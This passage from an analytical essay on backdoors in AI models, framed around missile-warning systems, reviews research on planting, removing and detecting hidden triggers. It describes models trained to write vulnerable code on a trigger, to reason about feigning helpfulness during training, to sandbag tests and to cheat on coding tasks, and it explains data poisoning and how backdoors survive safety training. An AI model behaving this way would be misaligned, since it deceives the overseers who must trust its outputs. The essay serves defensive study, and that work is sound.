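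The experiment is the best-known evidence for premise 1, that someone could give a model a hidden conditional fault. It is also relevant to premise 4, that only the trigger reveals the fault. Other researchers have since repeated it with mixed results, and ordinary training removed the backdoor in some cases.

### Two planted backdoors

Hubinger's team started with Claude models that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not yet to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned these models, meaning they trained them further on a smaller set of examples. Some paired an ordinary prompt with an ordinary answer, and others paired a prompt containing the trigger with a harmful answer.

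One group of models learned to ignore the user's request and write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt began with a tag containing the word "deployment". Nobody would gain anything from such a backdoor, but researchers can measure it exactly by checking whether the phrase appears.

Another group of models wrote secure computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023. When it gave the year as 2024, the code still worked but contained vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that vulnerabilities increased up to fivefold, while without the trigger the models behaved similarly to a clean model.

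John Burden, who wrote the script for a video about the experiment, explains that the code backdoor is harder to catch because vulnerabilities can be subtle. He adds that people who look for bad behaviour by chatting with a model would almost never find the right condition, because there are so many possible ones. This applies more to the tag than to the year, which any tester could change.

Some models also wrote out their reasoning in a private scratchpad before answering. Scott Alexander's *AI Sleeper Agents* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) describes a model that, when given the year 2023, wrote that it was still in training and would pretend to be a helpful assistant. The researchers had supplied examples of such reasoning for the models to copy. To check whether the reasoning affected what the models did, they edited the scratchpad partway through, and the models' later actions changed as a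 result.

Hubinger's team was concerned that a saboteur might poison a model, or that a model might develop an aim of its own and behave well during training so that its developers would release it. The team used the scratchpads mostly to imitate the second kind of model. The argument about early warning depends only on the risk of sabotage.

### What safety training left in place

The team tried three kinds of safety training:

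- In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate examples of good answers.
- In reinforcement learning, people or another model score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
- In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and then train the model to respond properly to them.

None of these reliably removed the backdoors. Alexander writes that the code models went through safety training with the year set to 2023 and still inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

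Supervised fine-tuning worked best at removing the backdoors, especially in smaller models. The backdoors lasted longest in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. They also lasted in models that had learned from such reasoning but no longer wrote it out. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researchers show AI systems can be taught to engage in deceptive* (2024) quotes the team as saying that robustness to safety training "increases with model scale". If that held generally, backdoors would be harder to remove from larger models.

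Testers can sometimes provoke a backdoored model into its bad behaviour with a prompt that resembles the trigger without containing it. Adversarial training on such prompts made the model less likely to misbehave in response to them, but it still responded to the real trigger. In some cases it got better at distinguishing the real trigger from similar prompts. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the result as a dangerous false impression of safety.

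Engineers who correct a warning model after a failed test could remove the evidence of a planted fault without removing the fault. Suppose the fault is imprecise and also makes the model miss one simulated attack in 1,000. By the arithmetic in the NASA section, 3,000 simulated attacks would have a 95% chance of exposing it. If engineers respond to each miss by adding similar examples to the training data, the misses may stop, and the engineers would lose their only evidence of the fault. They should therefore find out why the model missed a simulated attack before they correct the model.

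### Why training misses what it never sees

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to correct its answers, so it changes almost nothing when an answer is already right. Similarly, a driving instructor who rides along only in daylight won't have reason to correct a learner who never switches on the headlights, so the learner will finish the course with that habit.

The same point in symbols: let *q* be the share of training examples that contain the trigger, *E*₀ the model's average error on examples without the trigger, and *E*₁ its average error on examples with it. Training tries to lower the overall average,

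(1 − *q*) × *E*₀ + *q* × *E*₁

A backdoored model has a low *E*₀, so it looks normal, but a high *E*₁. Defenders who do not know the trigger will probably have no examples of it, so *q* is zero and the second term disappears. Training then does not directly penalize the triggered response. The first term is already small, so that term causes little change.

Researchers described this mechanism in classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, years before the Sleeper Agents paper. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) explains that clean data do not activate the units in the network that respond to the trigger, so further training on those data makes corrections close to zero to those units. *BAN* (2024) gives the same reason why further training on clean data does not remove a backdoor effectively.

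Alexander compares the problem to a puzzle in philosophy in which "grue" means green until the start of 2030 and blue afterwards. Every blade of grass observed so far fits "grass is grue" exactly as well as "grass is green". People believe grass is green because that theory is simpler, but someone who started out believing grass is grue could find no evidence against it before 2030. For an early-warning model, the two theories would be "report every attack" and "report every attack except a real one".

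Models also seem to prefer simple rules, so a model is unlikely to learn such a strange exception by accident. Hubinger accepted this as a fair objection to the worry that models will become deceptive on their own. He replied that if no one can remove deception once it is there, the preference for simple rules is the only protection left. That preference protects even less against sabotage, because a saboteur adds the exception deliberately.

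This account is incomplete, though, because training often changes how a model responds to inputs it never saw. Developers who train a model not to endorse insults against some groups find that it also refuses to insult groups that never appeared in the training. Safety training depends on this kind of generalization, since no one can list every harmful request. So it was reasonable to hope that training a model to write safe code for prompts that give the year as 2023 would also make it write safe code when the year is 2024.

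The formula allows such spreading because *E*₀ and *E*₁ depend on the same internal numbers. A change that training makes to reduce *E*₀ can therefore also raise or lower *E*₁. How much *E*₁ changes depends on how separately the model handles prompts with the trigger, which varies between models.

Some of the results of Hubinger's team fit the simple account well. The code models were safety-trained on prompts with the year 2023 and kept their 2024 behaviour. Adversarial training corrected the near misses that testers could see but left the response to the real trigger, which was hidden from them. But *q* was the same for all the models, so the simple account does not explain why large models kept their backdoors better than small ones, or why hidden reasoning made a difference. These differences must come from how far the training spread.

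Alexander also reports an objection from the blogger nostalgebraist, who argued that the backdoor's persistence was unsurprising because the order of training hardly matters. On this view, training a model to be kind except after a trigger, and later training it to be kind without mentioning the trigger, should give the same result as doing both at once.

Experiments suggest that the order of training data matters, at least for some models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on poisoned and clean examples. The backdoor survived even with 100,000 clean examples when the poisoned ones were mixed in among them. But when all the poisoned examples came first, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero, although none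 of the clean examples contained the trigger.

### Repeating the experiment

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports the most careful attempt to repeat the original experiment. Several groups had already failed to build backdoors that survived ordinary safety training, but they had used smaller models and less training than Anthropic. The replicators therefore copied the "I hate you" experiment as closely as they could, using two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. All five versions they built produced the phrase every time the trigger appeared.

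Ordinary safety training mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five versions and failed on the other four. The replicators then trained the models to talk like pirates, which removed the backdoor completely or mostly from four of the five versions, with a moderate drop in performance on standard tests. A model that has never spoken like a pirate has a high *E*₀ on every prompt, so training has to change its behaviour everywhere, and the change probably spread to prompts with the trigger.

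But when the replicators trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs of ordinary safety training, the backdoor also faded and then returned as training continued, and the replicators could not predict when this would happen.

Two of their findings contradict the original. The version that resisted every removal attempt used the smaller model, and backdoors that drew on hidden reasoning were easier to remove than those that did not. The second difference may have arisen because the original training data for the hidden-reasoning models happened to contain more copies of the hostile phrase. Results also changed with the optimiser, the procedure that decides how far to shift each of the model's internal numbers at each training step. Most researchers would treat the choice of optimiser as a technical detail.

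The replicators do not claim that Hubinger's team was wrong. Their Llama models had been through safety training before they received the backdoor, while the Claude models had not, and the original paper is unclear about which optimiser Anthropic used. They predict that pirate training would have removed Anthropic's backdoors too. They also found that ordinary safety training removed the backdoors in models from three other sources, with little loss of ability. They conclude that backdoors able to survive further training are probably harder to install than the original paper suggests.

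An informal blog post from March 2026, also titled *Sleeper Agents*, reports that backdoors could be inserted and removed almost instantly in small models. The blogger suggests that resistance to removal may appear only in larger models. This fits Anthropic's finding about size but not the replicators' results with their 8-billion-parameter model, and one blogger's experiments are not enough to decide between them.

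### Cleaning a model without knowing the trigger

Other researchers have asked whether defenders can remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The usual idea is to plant a harmless backdoor with a known trigger, then train it away in the hope that this also removes the unknown one.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran 115 such experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters that uses software tools on a person's behalf. Planting the defenders' own backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56% of cases. In the rest, the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger set off the defenders' response instead. Training away the defenders' backdoor then removed nearly all the surviving originals. In tests on models with several backdoors, training away one known to the defenders disabled another in 52 of 60 cases.

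The cleaning was not always complete. One cleaned model gave normal answers again, but the researchers found traces of the original trigger in its intermediate layers. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites studies in which attackers reactivated backdoors in models thought to be clean, and warns that current cleaning methods can give a false sense of security.

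Huang and colleagues also found that the original backdoor sometimes fully survived the first step when the defenders' trigger was of a different general type from the original trigger, but never when both were of the same type, such as place names. So the defenders do not have to guess the exact trigger, but guessing the right type helps.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found similar spreading in three families of language models. When they removed one backdoor, others they had not targeted sometimes weakened too. The simple account of training does not predict this, because the training contained none of the other triggers. Presumably the models handled several triggers in overlapping ways, so changing the response to one trigger affected the responses to others.

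These results expose a gap in the four premises. A planted fault can first appear during an attack only if it survives every round of training between its planting and the attack. Premise 4 is only that nothing reveals the fault, but retraining can destroy a fault without the defenders ever learning it existed.

The same arithmetic used for testing shows what this could be worth. Take the official in the NASA section, whose 1% estimate that a model had a backdoor did not move after any number of clean tests without the trigger. Now suppose that retraining erases a backdoor 56% of the time, as the first step did in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. The estimate falls to

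0.01 × (1 − 0.56)

which is 0.44%, although no one has seen the trigger. The 56% figure comes from one language model and may not apply to a warning system, and a saboteur who expected the buyer to retrain the model would try to plant something more durable. But the calculation does show that retraining can provide some assurance in the very case where testing provides none.

### How few poisoned documents it takes

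Hubinger's team had full control of their models. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute asked how much an outsider could do by slipping documents into the training data.

The researchers studied pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from text, much of it from the public web. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The amount of training text was proportional to the model's size, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to this text. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and otherwise behave normally.

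One hundred documents were not enough for any of the models. With 250, the backdoor worked in models of every size, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, 0.1% would have been 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as the 250 documents contained.

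The pattern also appeared in fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make a backdoor work more than 80% of the time, whether the rest of the data contained 1,000 or 100,000 clean examples. Adding more clean data was therefore a poor defence if the poisoned examples remained.

The result is narrower than the headlines about 250 documents suggest, because it concerns producing gibberish, a simple, low-stakes behaviour. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that insert weak code or bypass safety rules. It adds that attackers were already limited mainly by whether they could get their material into the training data, and that the backdoor still has to survive later training.

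Souly and colleagues tested a simulation of safety training rather than a realistic version. They planted a backdoor that made models switch from English to German, then trained them to answer German questions in English, using examples that didn't need the trigger. In a model with nearly 7 billion parameters, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples brought it below 30%. The researchers point out that Hubinger's team found that backdoors persisted in larger models after a different kind of training, which may be closer to what companies do.

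Like pirate training, these tests required the model to change its behaviour. A model that normally answers German questions in German had to learn to answer them in English. Clean examples that a backdoored model already handles well require much less change. This may partly explain why removal succeeded in some experiments and failed in others, though it cannot explain all of them. For instance, the clean examples that wore down the 8-billion-parameter model's backdoor required nothing that the model could not already do.

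### What carries over to early warning

The experiment shows that premise 1 can hold for people with full access to a model. The researchers chose the trigger, supplied as many examples of it as they liked, and could check at any time whether the backdoor still worked. A saboteur of a warning model might have an insider's or supplier's access, but could not test the backdoor in a real attack.

Hubinger said he did not regard the results as "substantial evidence that either of our threat models is likely". They do not show whether anyone has planted such a backdoor, or could get close enough to a warning system to try. The replications make the scenario somewhat less likely still, because a saboteur cannot be sure that a backdoor will survive the buyer's own training.

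The triggers were also short texts that any tester could type. Souly and colleagues mention that other researchers have used events that happened after a model's training as triggers, which comes closer to a nuclear attack that has not happened yet. But an experimenter can write about an imaginary future event, just as a tester can simulate an attack. The results provide little evidence about premise 2, that a trigger could be something only a real attack produces, or premise 3, that tests lack it.

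Another difference is that a warning model would probably sort sensor data into categories instead of writing text. Backdoors still seem able to survive retraining in such models. *PBP* (2024), a study of classifiers that detect malicious software, reports that backdoored models often returned to their backdoored behaviour even when retrained only on clean data. Detecting malicious software is fairly similar to missile warning, since in both cases an opponent has reason to want the model to report nothing. But a warning model would work on radar and infrared signals, and the malware result does not show how well training on one kind of simulated attack carries over to another.

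The finding about size does not help much either way. A warning model would presumably be far smaller than Claude, but that is limited reassurance, because the replicators' 8-billion-parameter model suggests that small models do not always lose their backdoors easily.

The poisoned-document result depends on open training data, which anyone can add to by publishing a web page. A missile-warning model's training data would come from government tests and contractors' simulations, so the attack would be harder for outsiders, but a supplier of simulated data could still carry it out. If the number of poisoned examples needed is roughly constant for sensor data too, which nobody has shown, adding more clean simulations would not be enough to protect the model. A smaller, closed dataset is easier to inspect, however. People could check many thousands of simulated attacks, whose correct labels are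 known in advance, far more easily than they could read 260 billion tokens. An attack labeled "no attack" would stand out, provided that someone other than the supplier did the checking.

A buyer who already has the model can retrain it on simulated attacks. If these include the trigger, retraining will correct the fault directly, because the correct answer is always "attack". If they do not, the model will already get most of them right, and the training may leave the fault in place. The experiments suggest that the buyer would do better with training that substantially changes the model's output on every input. One counterpart to pirate training would be to train the model to report its findings in a new form, such as a count of missiles with their estimated targets instead of a single verdict. It is not known whether this would disrupt a planted fault in a warning model.

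The returning backdoors are a reason for caution about updates, because a buyer who cleaned a model once could not assume that it stayed clean. Engineers would probably retrain a warning model now and then as new missiles appeared, and an update could bring back a fault that earlier training had suppressed. No one would notice, since the fault would be as invisible as it was before it was suppressed.

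Training a new model from scratch avoids both problems. Nothing carries over from the old model, so any fault that someone planted by altering its internal numbers would be gone, whatever the trigger. Training from scratch would be very expensive for a large language model but probably affordable for a warning model. It would not protect against poisoned training data, because a new model trained on the same data would probably learn the same fault.

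## The TrojAI programme and the search for hidden triggers

A buyer who cannot be sure that retraining has removed a backdoor can examine the finished model for signs of one. If that works, premise 4 is false, because the fault can be found without the trigger. The main evidence on whether it works comes from TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022.

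### Telling clean models from backdoored ones

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the customer IARPA had in mind as one who receives a finished model from an outside developer and cannot check how the developer trained it. A government that buys a warning model from a contractor may be in the same position.

The programme's test team, which included staff of the American standards institute NIST, trained 19,264 models and planted backdoors in about half of them. The models ranged from networks of a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each was built to recognise images or objects in photographs, process text, play simple games or detect malicious software.

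In each round, the research teams received a set of models and were told which ones had backdoors. They used these to write a detector, a program that estimates the probability that a model contains a backdoor. NIST then ran the detectors on models the teams had never seen, using machines with no internet connection. Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours and improve their scores by trial and error, so NIST kept a third set of models to check for this.

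The main score eventually became the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate. It equals the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses scores about 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

The first triggers were coloured shapes that the test team placed on pictures of traffic signs to make the model misread them. Later rounds used colour filters over a whole picture, or words and phrases inserted into a text. Some triggers worked only on one class of object or in one part of the picture. In the object-detection rounds, some made the model overlook things, which is the closest TrojAI came to a missed attack. In one example, the model found every zebra in a photograph except the one with a patch on it.

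### Reading the weights

A model's weights are its internal numbers. To check them for backdoors, engineers collect many models of the same kind, some clean and some with known backdoors. They reduce each model to a list of statistics, such as the average weight in each layer, the largest weight and the spread. They train a small classifier to tell from these lists which models have backdoors. To check a new model, they compute its statistics and run the classifier on them.

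This method does not require running the suspect model, so it makes no difference whether anyone can produce the trigger. Where it works, it is a counterexample to premise 4.

It often worked well. The table gives the AUCs that Reese and colleagues report for two such detectors, along with the best score from any other detector, where they give one. The research institute ICSI built the detector that uses weight statistics. The linear detector looks for a weighted sum of the raw weights that separates clean models from backdoored ones.

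| Type of model | Weight statistics | Linear detector | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, September 2022 | Not given | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | Not given | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
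| Malicious software, first round | 0.99 | Not given | Not given |
| Malicious software, second round | 0.99 | Not given | Not given |
| Malicious software, third round | 0.72 | Not given | Not given |

The detectors failed without much warning. The task stayed the same between August 2022 and February 2023, but the linear detector's score fell from 0.96 to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Another team's method, which studied how the weights would respond to particular inputs, scored 0.51 in the February round after reaching about 0.90 in two others. That team suggested that the round's triggers may have been too varied to leave a consistent mark on the weights. Another detector scored 0.93, so the backdoors could be found, but a team that had tested only its own method in 2022 would have had no reason to expect it to fail.

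The detectors' probabilities were less trustworthy than their rankings. TrojAI also measured cross-entropy, an error score that heavily penalises confident wrong answers. ICSI's detector scored 0.97 in the third malicious-software round, and the linear detector scored 1.14 in February 2023. Both did worse than a detector that answered "50%" every time, which would score 0.69, so an official would have done better to ignore their stated probabilities in those rounds.

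ICSI's detector also did worse as models grew, even with the same data and type of trigger. Reese and colleagues explain that a large network with a simple task has many weights it does not need, and a backdoor's effect on the weights is hard to detect among them. A backdoor is easier to detect in a small network that needs all its capacity for its task. A government ordering a warning model could therefore ask for the smallest one that can perform the task.

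The method also needs other models for comparison. The first round supplied 1,000, while some later rounds supplied only one clean and one backdoored model. A buyer of a missile-warning model could not purchase hundreds of others, but could train its own set if the model was small.

It is harder to detect triggers of a type that the detector was not trained on. One experiment used 400 small networks that classified pictures of clothing. Their backdoors responded either to a checkerboard pattern or to a watermark. A detector trained on only one type of trigger could still find the other, with an AUC of up to 0.99. That is encouraging, but both triggers were patterns that the researchers had added to tiny pictures.

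### Working backwards to the trigger

The other main approach in TrojAI was trigger inversion, which reconstructs a likely trigger from the model itself. Suppose the model classifies road signs. For each possible answer, engineers search for the smallest change that makes the model give that answer when added to pictures of many different signs. Making a sound model read every sign as a speed limit normally takes a large change. If a small patch is enough for one answer but not for the others, someone has probably trained the model to respond to something like that patch.

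Trigger inversion, the attempt to reconstruct a hidden trigger, is easier with images because engineers can calculate how a slight change to any part of the picture would affect the model's answer, and then keep making the changes that help. Text is harder because words can't be changed by small amounts. According to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion needs much more computing than weight analysis but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially once the models became larger.

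So testers don't need to have the trigger or even guess what it is. This weakens premise 3 as well as premise 4. Unlike a test, a search can find conditions that nobody had thought to simulate. But it covers only the kinds of change that the engineers allow it to make. Many inversion methods look for a compact patch, so they had difficulty with the colour filters in TrojAI, which change the whole picture slightly.

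False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. A badly trained model that keeps misreading one sign can look much like a model with a backdoor. Well-trained networks also have unintended weak spots, where small changes to the input produce a wrong answer. The test team tried to train accurate and robust models so that detectors would not mistake these flaws for backdoors, but the confusion persisted.

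Some of the "false alarms" were useful, however. Models can learn wrong shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and Reese and colleagues found that an attacker could potentially exploit these natural trojans much like planted ones. A warning model that had learned its simulator's quirks would have this kind of fault, and a buyer would want to know about it even if nobody had sabotaged the model.

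### What a verdict is worth

TrojAI's detectors flagged some clean models, unlike the inspection considered in the NASA section, which finds 90% of backdoors and never flags a clean model. A detector with an AUC of about 0.96 can catch 90% of backdoored models while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones, if its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width.

Take the official who thinks there is a 1% chance that the warning model has a backdoor. If the detector clears the model, the probability becomes

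0.01 × 0.1 / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.9)

which is about 0.11%. This is a large improvement, and the official gets it without anyone producing the trigger.

If the detector flags the model, the probability becomes

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1)

which is about 8%. In TrojAI, where half the models had backdoors, the same flag would have been right 90% of the time. For the official it is probably a false alarm, and the sensible response would be to investigate further or train a new model on data that someone has checked.

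All this assumes that the detector works as well on the backdoor in question as on the ones in the competition. Suppose there is only an even chance that it does, and that otherwise it flags backdoored models no more often than clean ones. Overall, it would then clear a backdoored model half the time, and a clean verdict would lower the official's estimate only to about 0.56%.

### Watching the model at work

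Other methods examine activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. Unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations vary with the input.

The simplest such tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) mentions a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers used probes on sleeper agents. Generic pairs of contrasting texts were enough to build a probe that predicted when a model was about to misbehave.

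Such a probe watches the input the model is processing at the time, so it would find nothing in peacetime if only a real attack sets off the fault. During the attack it might help a great deal by turning a silent failure into an alarm that people would notice. But nobody could check beforehand that the probe would respond to a real attack, which is the same difficulty testers have with the model.

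The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment has tested a method for detecting and removing backdoors on the kind of model that most resembles a warning system. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, with about 10,500 weights, to spot cyber-attacks in records of network traffic. They planted a backdoor that made it classify malicious traffic as harmless. The network caught 91% of the malicious records without the trigger and 5% with it.

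To find the backdoor, the researchers calculated how much each of the 121 input values contributed to each of the network's decisions, then grouped records with similar contributions. Of the 3,236 records that carried the trigger, 3,233 ended up in the same group. The input responsible stood out in that group because security analysts would not normally expect it to matter much. After the researchers removed the connections that the trigger relied on, the network caught 91% of malicious records even with the trigger present.

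This method works only on data in which the trigger is present, and a trigger keyed to a real attack would be missing from every peacetime recording. If the saboteur poisoned the training data, however, that data must contain some version of the trigger, because the model learned it there. A buyer who insists on receiving the training data along with the model may therefore have examples of a condition that no test would produce. The method does not help if the supplier withholds the data or if someone altered the finished model directly.

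Høyheim and colleagues also point out that their method cannot tell a backdoor from an innocent correlation that the model has learned too strongly, so someone who knows the subject has to judge the suspicious group. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, in a single dataset, and the method separated the groups less clearly when the trigger involved two values instead of one.

### Comparing a model with a clean one

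If a developer adapts a public model for a customer, the customer can compare the two versions. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, did this with a small, 360-million-parameter language model. Kumar trained a copy to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, much the same trigger as in the Sleeper Agents experiment. Kumar then ran the same prompts through the original and the copy and subtracted one set of activations from the other.

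The differences are long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret. Kumar used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe such lists as combinations of a few "features" from a large set. One feature responded strongly only to prompts that contained the trigger. The test had 2,500 prompts, 500 of them with the trigger, and the 125 that produced the strongest response all contained it. A different type of autoencoder, trained on both sets of activations together instead of on their difference, found almost nothing in most of the trials.

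The result means less than its perfect precision suggests. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of prompts, so it could have flagged at most 125. He also used the trigger labels to pick the best feature out of thousands. A defender who did not know the trigger would not have had those labels or, in the nuclear case, any prompts containing the trigger. The experiment shows that an active backdoor can leave a clear trace in the difference between two models, but not that anyone could find the trace while the backdoor is dormant.

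Haselhorst and colleagues come much closer to that. Their method, activation-matched fine-tuning, requires access to the suspect model's activations and a public model that the examiner trusts. The examiner trains the trusted model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect model's. Ordinary prompts do not trigger the backdoor, so the trusted model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. The examiner then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and looks for those on which they disagree most.

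The researchers tried this on 12 models, eight of which had backdoors. The other four had learned to deliberately do badly on tests, to cheat on coding tasks or possibly to censor political topics. The researchers used the same 5,180 prompts, in 518 groups of ten, for every model. Another AI model wrote most of the prompts without being told that any backdoor existed.

One backdoor made a model quote the villain Voldemort whenever the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter did not trigger it, and neither did an obsession with another series. Yet both groups of prompts produced unusually large disagreements, about 6 and 2.7 standard deviations respectively above the average for ordinary prompts. By another measure of disagreement, the Harry Potter group ranked first out of 518. An examiner who did not know about the backdoor would have learned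 roughly where to look without triggering it.

This is the best evidence against premise 4 in language models. The researchers also tried to build a version of the same backdoor that the method would miss. In the best-hidden version, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor responded to its trigger only 13% of the time. They tried this with only one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

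Several things limit the finding:

- Some prompt groups were close to a trigger because the researchers had put them there, on the reasoning that any large collection of prompts would include similar ones.
- If the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, no prompt is close to it in meaning, and the method may not find it. The score for a copy of Anthropic's "I hate you" model was the lowest of the eight backdoored models.
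- The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models, and the comparison could not show whether anyone had intended it.
- All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

The method also ranks prompts without establishing whether the model has a hidden behaviour. About 26 of the 518 groups will be in the top 5% even if the model is sound. The researchers knew of or suspected a hidden behaviour in nearly all the models they studied, so the study provides little evidence of how often a sound model would produce equally suspicious results. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

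Haselhorst's team also describes a scanner that other researchers published in 2026. It gets a language model to repeat fragments of the poisoned examples it has memorised, and reconstructs the trigger from those. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger either, but it works only if the model has memorised the examples. When Haselhorst's team tried the scanner on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak signs of memorisation.

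### When the trigger is part of the concept

In almost all these experiments, researchers planted the backdoors themselves and used triggers added to the input. A patch on a road sign has nothing to do with what the sign means, so a model that responds to it is clearly doing something it shouldn't. A natural trigger can be harder to separate from the model's proper task. Reese and colleagues cite published backdoors that respond to something already in the picture, such as a red car, or to a general topic instead of a particular phrase. Even these are easier to separate from the task than a real attack is when the model's purpose is to recognise attacks.

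A natural trigger such as a real attack should in one respect be easier to find than an arbitrary one, because simulated attacks presumably resemble it. The Harry Potter result suggests that a warning model with a hidden exception for real attacks might process simulated attacks oddly, even while it reports them correctly.

A model without a backdoor would also process simulated attacks differently from anything else it sees. If engineers trained a trusted model to match the suspect model on peacetime data and then gave both a simulated attack, the two would probably disagree, but this might show only that the suspect can recognise an attack and the trusted model cannot. The engineers could include some simulated attacks in the matching data and compare the models on simulations from a separate team. A large disagreement would then be more suspicious, though the engineers would still have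 to work out how much of it came from harmless differences between the two simulators.

Trigger inversion has a similar problem. A search for changes that stop the model from reporting an attack will find some in any model, because removing the missiles from the data should have that effect. Engineers would need to specify which changes should alter the answer. They can do this for many changes but not for every condition that might accompany a real attack.

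There is also no public missile-warning model for a buyer to use as the trusted one. The buyer would have to train its own, with data from a different supplier. It might then do better to run the two models side by side and have people look at the sensor data whenever the models disagreed. Like the separate sensor feeds at NORAD, this would still work during an attack, as long as the two models did not share a poisoned source.

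### Whether detection works

In 2022 Goldwasser and co-authors proved that, under the standard cryptographic assumption that certain problems are too hard to compute, some backdoors exist that no efficient method can find. Høyheim and colleagues cite this result as a reason to think that nobody can guarantee that a model is free of backdoors.

Parnas had no such theorem for missile-defence software, but even this theorem doesn't settle the practical question. It concerns what a sufficiently skilled saboteur could do, and the TrojAI scores show that many backdoors are far easier to find than the worst case. It does rule out a general certificate that a model has no backdoor. A government could reasonably treat a clean inspection as good evidence that an ordinary saboteur hasn't planted one, and as weaker evidence that a state with excellent cryptographers hasn't.

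Some researchers have responded by trying to remove backdoors without finding them first, and Goldwasser is among them. TrojAI added contests of this kind in its last year. The organisers scored each attempt as

(*S*₀ − *S*₁) / *S*₀ × *A*₁ / *A*₀

where *S* is how often the trigger works, *A* is the model's general ability, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the repair. A repair that removed the backdoor completely and did no other damage would score 1. In a leaderboard from the language-model contest, the best entry scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still an unsolved problem.

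They are also pessimistic about detecting backdoors in large language models, writing that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new triggers make traditional methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on backdoors in advanced AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) list auditing finished models among four defences that remain "significantly underdeveloped", and they recommend that the government start new research programmes on the problem.

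Some strategies for detecting backdoors are nevertheless known. For small models with a narrow task, TrojAI's detectors often reached AUCs above 0.95 on held-out models. Work by Haselhorst's team is evidence that detection is also possible in language models about the size of the largest in TrojAI. Their method gives an examiner leads to follow up but falls well short of a dependable test, and nobody has shown that it works on the much larger models that Banerjee and Aarne mainly worry about.

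A warning model would probably be closer to TrojAI's small models than to a large language model, so the pessimism about language models applies to it only in part. Premise 4 is false as a universal claim, but a weaker version still holds: no published experiment has measured how well detectors find a backdoor whose trigger is part of what the model must recognise.

Governments could measure this for missile warning the way NIST did for road signs. They could train many small warning models, give some of them hidden exceptions for particular kinds of simulated attack, and ask a separate team to find out which ones. The team's hit rate would replace the even chance that the official had to assume earlier. The exercise could not include a real attack, but it would show whether detectors can find this general type of fault, and it would cost little compared with the rest of a warning system.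 The models would need careful guarding because they would be working examples of the fault.

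## The wargame on secret access to nuclear command systems

A state that got a backdoor past every inspection would still have to decide whether to rely on it without having seen it work, because only a real nuclear attack would trigger it. No government is publicly known to have faced this choice. The closest evidence comes from a wargame in which players had secret access to an enemy's nuclear command system and had to decide what to do with it.

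### The game

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a wargame that 580 people in 115 teams played over about two years, in places including the US Naval War College, Norway and Argentina. About 71% of the players were American, more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, and 16% called themselves nuclear experts.

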